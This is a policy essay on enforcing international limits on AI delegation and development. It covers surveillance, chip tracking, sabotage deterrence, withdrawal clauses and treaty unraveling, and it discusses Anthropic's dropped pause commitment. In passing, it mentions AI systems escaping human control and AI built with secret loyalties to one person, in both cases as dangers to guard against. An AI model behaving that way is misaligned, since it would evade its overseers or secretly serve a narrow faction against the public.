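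Bostrom thinks that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, states would need to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so states might build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits this would make oppression more likely.

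Even a very accurate surveillance system would flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a country's 100 million residents are planning an attack, and the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with 99 plotters. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, which is true but reassuring only if a handful of them couldn't cause one.

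The argument is much weaker for delegation, because no single person will destroy a city by delegating decisions to AI. Bostrom thinks more surveillance usually isn't needed when many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, such as emitting greenhouse gases. The harm takes time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and "it is tolerable if a few of them slip through the cracks".

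He does think such cases may require a global authority that can compel every state to do its part. He warns that a world government could be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way.

Gradual disempowerment might not count as devastation under Bostrom's main definition, which requires harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade. People could lose their influence while output rose and nobody died. Disempowerment might qualify under another version of the hypothesis he mentions, which covers any permanent loss of humanity's future potential. But the case for drastic policing would then rest on a judgment about what makes a future bad, and people disagree about that much more than about whether destroying cities is bad.

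### How small a site inspectors can find

The MIRI draft agreement relies on locating chips rather than watching people. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, because they are large, use a lot of power and often appear in public reports. Intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. It's unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft nevertheless requires owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

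The table adds three rough calculations. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The training times scale up the draft's estimate for 16 chips. The last column uses the earlier example of small loan decisions, in which one chip does the work of 135 officers.

| H100s at the site | Power | Can authorities find it? | Time to reach the draft's training limit | Loan officers it could replace |
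|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Yes, hard to hide | 3 hours | 13.5 million |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably | 28 hours | 1.35 million |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days | 135,000 |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 13,500 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Harder still | 2 years | 2,160 |

Sixteen chips use about as much power as two or three home car chargers, so nobody will find them by satellite. Scher and colleagues propose that governments require owners to report their clusters. Governments would then check chip sellers' records and interview technicians who build data centres. Owners would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites. They could keep the chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them again.

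None of this requires watching people who don't own expensive chips, so for now the search for small outsiders to a training limit would mostly affect companies. It could require watching everyone if training costs fell far enough that people could train dangerous models on consumer computers.

Finding chips helps much less with enforcing a limit on delegation, because a lender could replace its loan officers with AI that runs on too few chips to need declaring. But the lender can't stay hidden, because its borrowers know who lent them money.

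The draft also restricts research, so it would have the United States and China interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could probably keep track of that many people, but not of the millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Delegation involves no similarly small group of experts to monitor, since any manager or official can hand decisions to an AI.

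### Challenge inspections and strikes

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might still uncover a hidden site. Under the draft, parties would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the agreement's Executive Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

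The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky. The draft also lets the United States and China carry out their own verification, so each would probably rely mainly on its spies to detect violations by the other.

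Article XII goes much further. If there is credible evidence that any state or group, including a non-party, is trying or about to try to build superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, a party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

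Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. They think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the draft limit it. They also appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack is imminent, and a non-party would never have accepted the draft's interpretation.

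These powers would be concentrated in the governments of the United States and China. The Executive Council reviews each strike afterwards, but either country could apparently veto a finding against itself. Together they can amend the agreement for everyone without a vote of the other parties. The draft's technical body must give both governments everything it learns, and verification may include giving the Council a way to switch off chips remotely. A small state that joined would accept all this without a vote, unless the Council admitted it as a member.

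Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people would probably control the first superintelligence with little public oversight. They add that governments already monitor people, inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow mandates, shared control and transparency can limit abuse. In earlier work, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a bad regime becoming permanent as "Mid" under both their preferred halt and today's light regulation, and "High" under an American project to dominate AI.

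This is a reasonable reply if superintelligence is near and a halt would prevent it. It is weaker for a limit on delegation, because the harm such a limit would prevent is slower and people would have more chances to resist or reverse it. Air strikes to stop a country from automating its tax office would be absurd. It also isn't very reassuring that governments already have extensive surveillance powers, since new powers would add to them.

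### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that states can restrain each other without a treaty. They expect a great power to sabotage any rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control, and they think this threat would deter states from starting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

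Sabotage could start with spying and covert damage to training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Defending against these attacks would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and they expect states to break treaties not backed by the threat of force.

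*Against racing to AGI* warns that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably slow progress without stopping it. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher add that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to observe and disrupt the project. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

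Deterrence by sabotage requires neither a global authority nor surveillance of ordinary people. But only a few states can credibly threaten a great power's data centres, so the others would depend on their judgment. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on how sabotage escalates, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services.

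Sabotage is a poor way to enforce a limit on delegation. A rival can wreck a training run before it finishes, but delegation goes on indefinitely, and a ministry whose data centre was damaged could rent other chips. The attack might also shut down hospitals that used the same site. In the earlier ten-actor example, one outsider's delegation caused each of the others a loss of 1. If sabotage brought even a 2% chance of a war in which every actor lost 100, the expected loss would be 2 each, twice what they could gain by stopping the delegation. An outsider that made the same calculation wouldn't believe a threat of sabotage.

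Fully automated AI research is the main exception. If a state let AI systems design their successors without human approval, its rivals might fear that it would gain a decisive advantage or lose control of the systems, and that fear would make their threats much more believable.

### Whether fear could make force unnecessary

A more hopeful view is that states will restrain themselves once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that world leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. It concedes that some nations might still be reckless, so a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement. Katzke and Futerman similarly think verification could be enough to prevent a race that would endanger all its participants.

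The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that shared fear is enough to secure limits on AI. Bostrom points out that both superpowers recognized and feared the threat of nuclear annihilation, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders facing defeat might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Before the first nuclear test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Fear seems to make agreements easier to reach, but it also makes leaders afraid of being the only one to comply.

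Fear would do even less to support most limits on delegation, apart from those on nuclear launch, because people don't expect to die when, for example, a foreign bank replaces its loan officers with AI.

### What enforcers could do with their power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperformed the best human experts at cyberattacks, strategy and weapons design could remove that dependence. The paper names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that coups could happen even in established democracies.

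An agency that enforced limits on AI could be useful to someone plotting to seize power. It would know where the important chips were, and might be able to switch them off. A president who controlled it could shut down the AI systems of courts, newspapers and opposition parties and keep the government's own running. If the agency also watched ordinary people, the president would know who was organising protests.

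In the past, mass surveillance needed many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees, or one for every 180 residents, and a large network of informers. Bostrom's Panopticon would have AI do most of this work. An agency set up to keep humans making decisions would thus be tempted to delegate its own. If it did, the people who might have refused an unjust order would no longer be involved.

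A limit on delegation should therefore apply to its enforcers first. If an agency's software flagged 100,000 people a day, and a person had to spend ten minutes on each case before the agency acted, it would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. This would burden an honest agency, but it would also make mass repression slower and harder to hide.

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules against misuse, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties (hidden tendencies to serve one person) and giving several groups access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Enforcers could likewise divide their powers, so that one body found suspected sites, a court authorised searches, and a third body controlled any off switch. This division would protect people better within a democracy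 than between states, because no world court could overrule the United States and China.

### Checks that don't require watching everyone

Because a limit on delegation can survive some cheating, inspectors only need to find enough of the large violators to keep honest firms in business. Occasional audits can do this. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loan decisions a year and saves $10 on each by skipping the loan officer, for a total of $1 million. If inspectors audit one lender in 20 each year and always detect cheating, a fine of more than $20 million makes cheating unprofitable. A small lender couldn't pay that, so the threat of losing its licence might work better.

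The audits can be small too, so nobody has to watch all of a lender's customers. If software alone decided 5% of the lender's applications, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however many applications the lender received. The hard part for the auditor would be recognising that software alone had made the decision.

People affected by a decision can also report violations. A rejected tenant could have the right to ask which person made the decision and to complain if no one did. American housing groups already test landlords for discrimination by sending pairs of similar applicants who differ in race or some other respect. Inspectors could similarly test whether landlords are making their own decisions as required, for example by checking whether they can explain them.

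Some checks can protect secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the operator was complying. The operator could delete the AI's memory of what it saw, which is impossible with a human inspector. An AI could also read a bank's records and report how long officers spent on each file, without revealing anything about borrowers. Both sides would have to trust the software, and a person should still decide what to do about a bad report.

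Similar checks could be built into chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tamper-resistant controls would take two to five years to develop. Such controls might show that a chip was running an approved model, but not that a person had thought about the model's answer.

Others would rather strengthen society's defences than rely on policing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better cybersecurity. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have capable AI before defenders have fixed their systems.

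Resilience could mean making it affordable to limit delegation to AI. If a government paid the $10 cost of a loan officer's review on 50 million applications a year, it would spend $500 million, and lenders that complied would no longer lose business to cheaper rivals that skipped the review. A hospital could train its staff to keep working when its software failed. Neither measure requires surveillance beyond ordinary accounting. But the subsidy would be expensive across large parts of the economy, and it would do nothing about an army whose drones fired faster.

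### A state data centre, a 1,000-chip firm and a hobbyist

Suppose a great power outside the agreement runs 100,000 H100s for its ministries, army and laboratories. Other governments could locate the site within days or weeks, but they couldn't tell from outside whether officials or the AI made the decisions. If the AI mostly handled taxes and permits, sanctions or negotiation would make more sense than force, since an attack would risk war and mainly hurt residents. If it did AI research with no human approval, other states might reasonably demand inspections and threaten sabotage. Either way, they wouldn't need to watch private citizens. The danger is that a few powerful states would decide which foreign projects were acceptable.

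A firm could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million. If it hid them in a party's territory, it could exceed the draft's training limit in about 12 days, and intelligence agencies might not notice. But its suppliers and staff would know. If 50 employees each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure within the year would be 64%. In practice, loyalty or fear might keep them all quiet, so governments would also need chip sales records.

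The same firm could make more than four million small loan decisions a day, so it would probably sell them to many lenders. Inspectors could find it by auditing those lenders, even if they never found its chips. The inspectors would need the powers that bank supervisors already have, including access to files and staff. Under a limit on delegation, this kind of outsider is the easiest to police without creating a dangerous new authority. If the firm moved to a haven, the parties could still require lenders at home to prove that a person made each decision.

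A hobbyist with a gaming graphics card might let an agent answer her email, invest her savings and choose a tenant for her spare flat. To detect this, a government would need software on her computer or access to her messages, and to be fair it would have to monitor everyone else too. It would gain almost nothing, because her email and savings are mostly her own business and a rejected tenant could complain. An agreement should leave her alone, even though many people like her might eventually make fewer decisions for themselves.

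The answer could be different if her model could help her make a pathogen that killed millions, because catching most such people wouldn't be enough. Even then, Bostrom suggests trying narrower measures first, such as licensing amateur biologists and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy machines that make it. These measures would restrict laboratories and their suppliers without monitoring home computers. They would fail if AI made mass killing possible with ordinary household materials, and governments would then face the choice Bostrom describes.

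## Withdrawal clauses and how agreements unravel

When trade pressure and policing fail to stop outsiders, a party can give up its own restraint in several ways. Withdrawal is a formal exit by one party, usually after a period of notice. Suspension halts a party's obligations, which are supposed to resume later. A party can also wait for expiry, which ends a treaty for everyone on a date or after an event specified in its text. Quiet non-compliance means staying a member while ignoring the rules.

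Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In climate policy, governments often fail to comply without announcing it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that parties to the Paris Agreement owed new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had submitted one by September. A limit on AI delegation would encourage the same behaviour. A government that regretted joining could leave the law in place and tell its inspectors to stop asking whether loan officers read their files, and the other parties might not find out for years.

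### Why states want a way out

Most treaties have a withdrawal clause, but some, such as the UN Charter, do not. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found withdrawal clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, cautions that most of the agreements in that sample had only two parties.

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Suppose a government thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining 2 a year from a limit on delegation and a 20% chance of losing 10 a year. Over ten years, a treaty it could never leave has an expected value of −4, so it refuses to join. If it can give a year's notice as soon as it learns that it is losing, it loses only 10 in the bad case, and the expected value rises to 14. With five years' notice, the expected value is 6.

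Easy exits also have a downside. If French banks expect their government to withdraw next year, they won't train new loan officers. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models this kind of trade-off and finds that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but that it is never best to make an agreement so shallow that nobody would ever want to leave.

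The most common notice periods for withdrawal are six and twelve months, according to Helfer. The departing state must keep obeying the treaty until the period ends, and it stays responsible afterwards for any earlier violations. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites the argument that long notice periods make sudden, opportunistic exits less likely.

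### North Korea and the "extraordinary events" clause

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Several arms control treaties use this wording, as does the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Most other treaties don't require a state to give reasons for leaving. But under the Article X wording, the departing state is usually the only judge of whether the events were extraordinary, so the clause can delay its exit and embarrass it but can't stop it from leaving.

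North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear sites. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency, and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many parties to the treaty have never recognised the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions, which didn't end the programme.

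The three-month notice period gave American diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, but it gave nobody any time in 2003. The treaty still didn't unravel, and no other party has used Article X. Japan and South Korea had the most to fear but stayed in, probably in part because the United States had promised to defend them.

### Whether an outsider catching up excuses a party

A party that found its notice period too long might look for a quicker way out in general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that scholars disagree about whether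 the rule works in practice.

Finke thinks a likely case under Article 62 would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. This seems doubtful for a limit on delegation. If an agreement has rules about outsiders, or a withdrawal clause written with them in mind, its parties foresaw the problem. An outsider's success also makes the obligation more burdensome but doesn't change what it requires. For example, a loan officer required to spend fifteen minutes on each application would still have to spend that time, even if foreign banks did not.

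The International Court of Justice has made it hard for a state to leave an agreement because circumstances have changed. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a dam agreement with Czechoslovakia, although Hungary argued that the project had become much less profitable and the region's politics had changed completely.

Ukraine made a similar argument in July 2025, when it announced that it was suspending the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. It said it couldn't have foreseen Russia's invasion when it joined. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) finds this hard to sustain, since the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. By the same reasoning, competition is a weak excuse for leaving a limit on delegation, since the limit exists because competition pushes states to delegate.

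Finke's case would be stronger if a treaty capped AI development and its parties had joined on the stated assumption that no outsider could build advanced AI. Even then, a state that relies on Article 62 must normally give the other parties at least three months to object, so this route is hardly quicker than an ordinary withdrawal clause.

### Twelve months or four

Article XV of the MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time it must hand over its declared chips and chipmaking machines, or make them permanently inoperable, while the other parties verify that it does. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They want it because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. After the withdrawal, other states could still use force to stop a dangerous project. A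 state determined to race would probably refuse to give up its chips, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which accepted sanctions to get nuclear weapons.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. He thinks the parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about the right size is 12 months, and the fastest anyone has completed a large one is about four, so he chooses four. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with such periods that Koremenos and Nau studied. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause.

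The table shows what each notice period would mean for a party that spots the construction after two months and gives notice immediately.

| Outsider's construction time | Notice period | When the party is free | Compared with the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | Month 6 | 6 months before it finishes |
| 12 months | 12 months | Month 14 | 2 months after |
| 4 months | 4 months | Month 6 | 2 months after |
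| 4 months | 12 months | Month 14 | 10 months after |

When an outsider builds at record speed, even Finke's four months is short enough only if the parties notice the construction on the day it starts.

Long notice does much less harm when the threat is another party that leaves openly. Suppose Brazil gives 12 months' notice, and Argentina decides a month later to follow. Argentina will be bound for one month after Brazil is free. The gap would be the same with four months' notice, because it depends on how quickly Argentina reacts, but the longer period gives the two governments more time to talk. Long notice therefore protects parties from each other's open withdrawal but leaves them exposed to outsiders and cheats, who give no notice.

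An agreement could therefore set a notice period of twelve months, shortened to four if its technical body confirmed that an outsider was close to overtaking the parties. The body would need to be independent, because any government in a hurry to leave would press it to find such an outsider.

A notice period also protects the remaining parties only from things the leaver can't prepare in advance. Poland's exit from the landmine ban took effect on 20 February 2026, and its prime minister had said it could mine its border within 48 hours (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). Similarly, a bank could install and test its lending software during the notice period while officers still made the decisions, then dismiss the officers on the first day it was allowed to.

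Requiring a withdrawing country to surrender hardware makes sense when the hardware is the danger. For a limit on delegation it would be excessive, because the country's hospitals would lose their AI too, and that would discourage unsure governments from joining. It would do more good to require the country to keep reporting for a year or two which decisions it had handed to AI, so that the remaining parties could judge how much they were losing.

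### A model of unraveling

Unraveling is a chain of withdrawals in which each exit gives the next party more reason to leave. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this logic with a riot that each person joins once enough others have.

Suppose ten states are parties to an agreement and an eleventh stays outside. Each party has a threshold, the number of outside states at which it will leave. The most nervous party leaves when one state is outside, the next when two are, and so on up to the most patient, which leaves when ten are.

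If all eleven had joined, nobody would leave. With one holdout, the party with a threshold of one outsider leaves, so two actors are outside. The party with a threshold of two then leaves, and so on until no parties remain.

If the second party's threshold is 3 instead of 2 and nothing else changes, the most nervous party still leaves, which puts two actors outside. No remaining party has a threshold of 2, so the other nine stay.

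The average threshold is 5.5 in one version and 5.6 in the other. A survey showing that governments would tolerate five or six outsiders on average would therefore be almost no help in predicting whether the agreement would last. It would be more useful to know which parties are closest to leaving and whether there is a gap between their thresholds and those of the rest.

The second version is still fragile. With two holdouts, the most nervous party leaves, which brings the number outside to three. The two parties with a threshold of 3 then leave, and everyone else follows. The same happens with one holdout if the most nervous party is so large that its exit counts as two.

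A party's threshold for leaving depends on what it gets from the agreement and what each outsider costs it. If the agreement is worth 6 to a state and each outsider costs it 2 in lost business, it leaves when three are outside. If the cost rises to 3, it leaves when two are. So an agreement that has held for years with one holdout can collapse without a new outsider to trigger it, because the existing holdout now costs the parties more. This is a serious worry for limits on delegation, since a rule that reserves the same share of work for people puts the parties further behind as AI gets faster.

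Treaty withdrawals come in clusters. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, an average of about eight from each of the 191. This is weak evidence that one withdrawal prompts others, because states often leave an old treaty together to join its replacement, and a single shock can push several out at once.

### The landmine ban

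The 1997 landmine treaty had 166 parties at its peak, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, as Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. The Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each exit took effect six months after notice.

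The five countries that withdrew all border Russia, and they were probably reacting to the same threat more than to each other, though their withdrawals look like a chain. The number of countries outside the treaty explains little. Russia had been outside it for 28 years, but its invasion of Ukraine and its mine-laying on a huge scale were new.

The withdrawals stopped there. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 members. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, and its foreign minister told Reuters' Fouche that it was important to keep a global stigma against anti-personnel mines. In a 2025 statement to the other members, Norway said it was worried about knock-on effects and invited the countries that were leaving to consider rejoining one day.

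Most other members had little reason to withdraw too, because a Polish minefield doesn't threaten Peru or take business from it. Limits on military delegation might hold in the same way, with only the neighbours of a dangerous outsider withdrawing. Limits on services that cross borders easily, such as online lending, are more exposed to further withdrawals.

The Mine Ban Treaty still lost more than five members. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines. In December 2025 the US defence secretary also lifted most American limits on using mines. The remaining parties expressed "regret" at the exits. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

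The treaty's withdrawal clause may have hastened the exits. A party that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends can't leave until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore tried to suspend the treaty instead, which the other parties rejected. Delval and Rogers argue that Russia's neighbours left in 2025 because they could still do so lawfully. The clause was meant to keep states in during a war, but it gave them a reason to leave before one started. An agreement on delegation that barred withdrawal during a crisis could have the same effect, with parties leaving at the first sign that an outsider was pulling ahead.

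### The INF and ABM treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after six months' notice, and sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the Americans did, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by that promise.

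China was outside the treaty and had built a large arsenal of these missiles. President Trump mentioned both China and Russia when he announced his plan to withdraw. Russia's cheating and China's absence therefore both played a part, and it is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough. The years of argument over Russia's missile suggest that quiet non-compliance can do as much damage as an open exit, because the other side eventually has to choose between tolerating it and leaving, and leaving ends a treaty between two states.

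Outsiders had a clearer role in the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. When the United States left in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped his government from protecting Americans against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. Neither group came close to matching American power. The day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear warhead agreement that had not yet entered into force. Leaving one treaty can thus lead to exits from others, and a party that left a limit on military AI might bring down a trade or climate agreement with the same partners.

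### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can limit themselves without a treaty, and can drop those limits without notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures weren't adequate for them, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. According to Time, the company still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

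Critics reply that such a policy restrains a company only when restraint is easy. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's reasoning is the holdout argument applied to a promise that only Anthropic had made. All its rivals were outside from the start, so as with landmines, the number of outsiders didn't change. The promise lasted about two and a half years, until it might have become hard to keep. This case is poor evidence about agreements with many parties, but good evidence that a safety-minded company will give up a promise that is hard to keep when nobody else has made it.

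The critics have a point that Anthropic could have kept the promise and made it conditional, by naming the rivals whose pause it would match and the evidence it would accept. In a trust dilemma, such an offer has little downside and may persuade the others to join. The company moved in that direction in September, when Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### Ways to stop the chain

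Since one party's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw, the cheapest remedy may be to help the few parties closest to leaving. If an agreement is worth 6 to a small country and each outsider costs it 3 in lost business, it leaves when two are outside. Subsidies for its loan officers that cut the cost to 2 would keep it in until three were outside, which was enough to save the agreement in the model. The other nine parties could pay for the subsidies together.

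An entry threshold delays an agreement until enough states have joined, so that no party has to restrain itself while many rivals don't. In the model, the agreement that unraveled because of one holdout would have lasted if it had started only once all eleven actors had joined. But requiring everyone to join would give every holdout a veto and a chance to demand payment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature it still isn't in force. Requiring members to account for a set share of world output or computing power would be safer, because no small state could block the agreement, though the United States or China still might.

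A treaty can also require a minimum number of parties to stay in force. The UN convention on women's political rights, for example, ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. When membership is near the minimum, as in the ten-actor example's agreement of four, no member can leave and still enjoy the others' restraint. But a government that wants the agreement to end can then end it alone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, one party's notice could end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

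Automatic review lets parties change a rule before it drives someone to withdraw. The MIRI draft schedules a conference every three years. Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years, and that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing it before then. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. He admits that with a fixed end date, AI developers could spend the last months preparing to race and lobbying against renewal.

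What happens when the parties disagree matters more than when they hold a review. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place unless the members of the Executive Council agree to change them. This protects the limits from short-term pressure but leaves an unhappy party no option except withdrawal. If the limits lapsed whenever the parties disagreed, any party could end them by refusing every proposal. For delegation, it might work better to hold a review whenever the measured gap between parties and outsiders passed an agreed size, since AI can change a great deal in three years.

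Reciprocal relaxation lets parties respond to an outsider without leaving the agreement. If an outsider's lenders start to take customers with fully automated loans, parties could keep every other rule but drop the loan-officer rule for that kind of loan, and restore it if the outsider changed course. In the model, if relaxing a rule burdens the other parties half as much as a full exit, then with one holdout only the most nervous party relaxes, and the others face the equivalent of one and a half outsiders. With two holdouts, three parties relax, and with three holdouts, five do. No party leaves in any of these cases.

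Treaties seldom allow such partial retreats. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that about 70% of sampled agreements had withdrawal provisions, but only 19% had escape clauses, which let a party temporarily set aside an obligation. One reason for caution about escape clauses is that a government under pressure from its banks would readily claim that competition from non-signatories justified using one, so someone other than that government should decide when the clause applies.

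Relaxing a rule is much faster than restoring it. A bank can stop using loan officers in a day, but it may need years to hire and train new ones. Parties could require lenders to keep some officers working during any relaxation, perhaps on one application in ten, so that someone could still train new hires.
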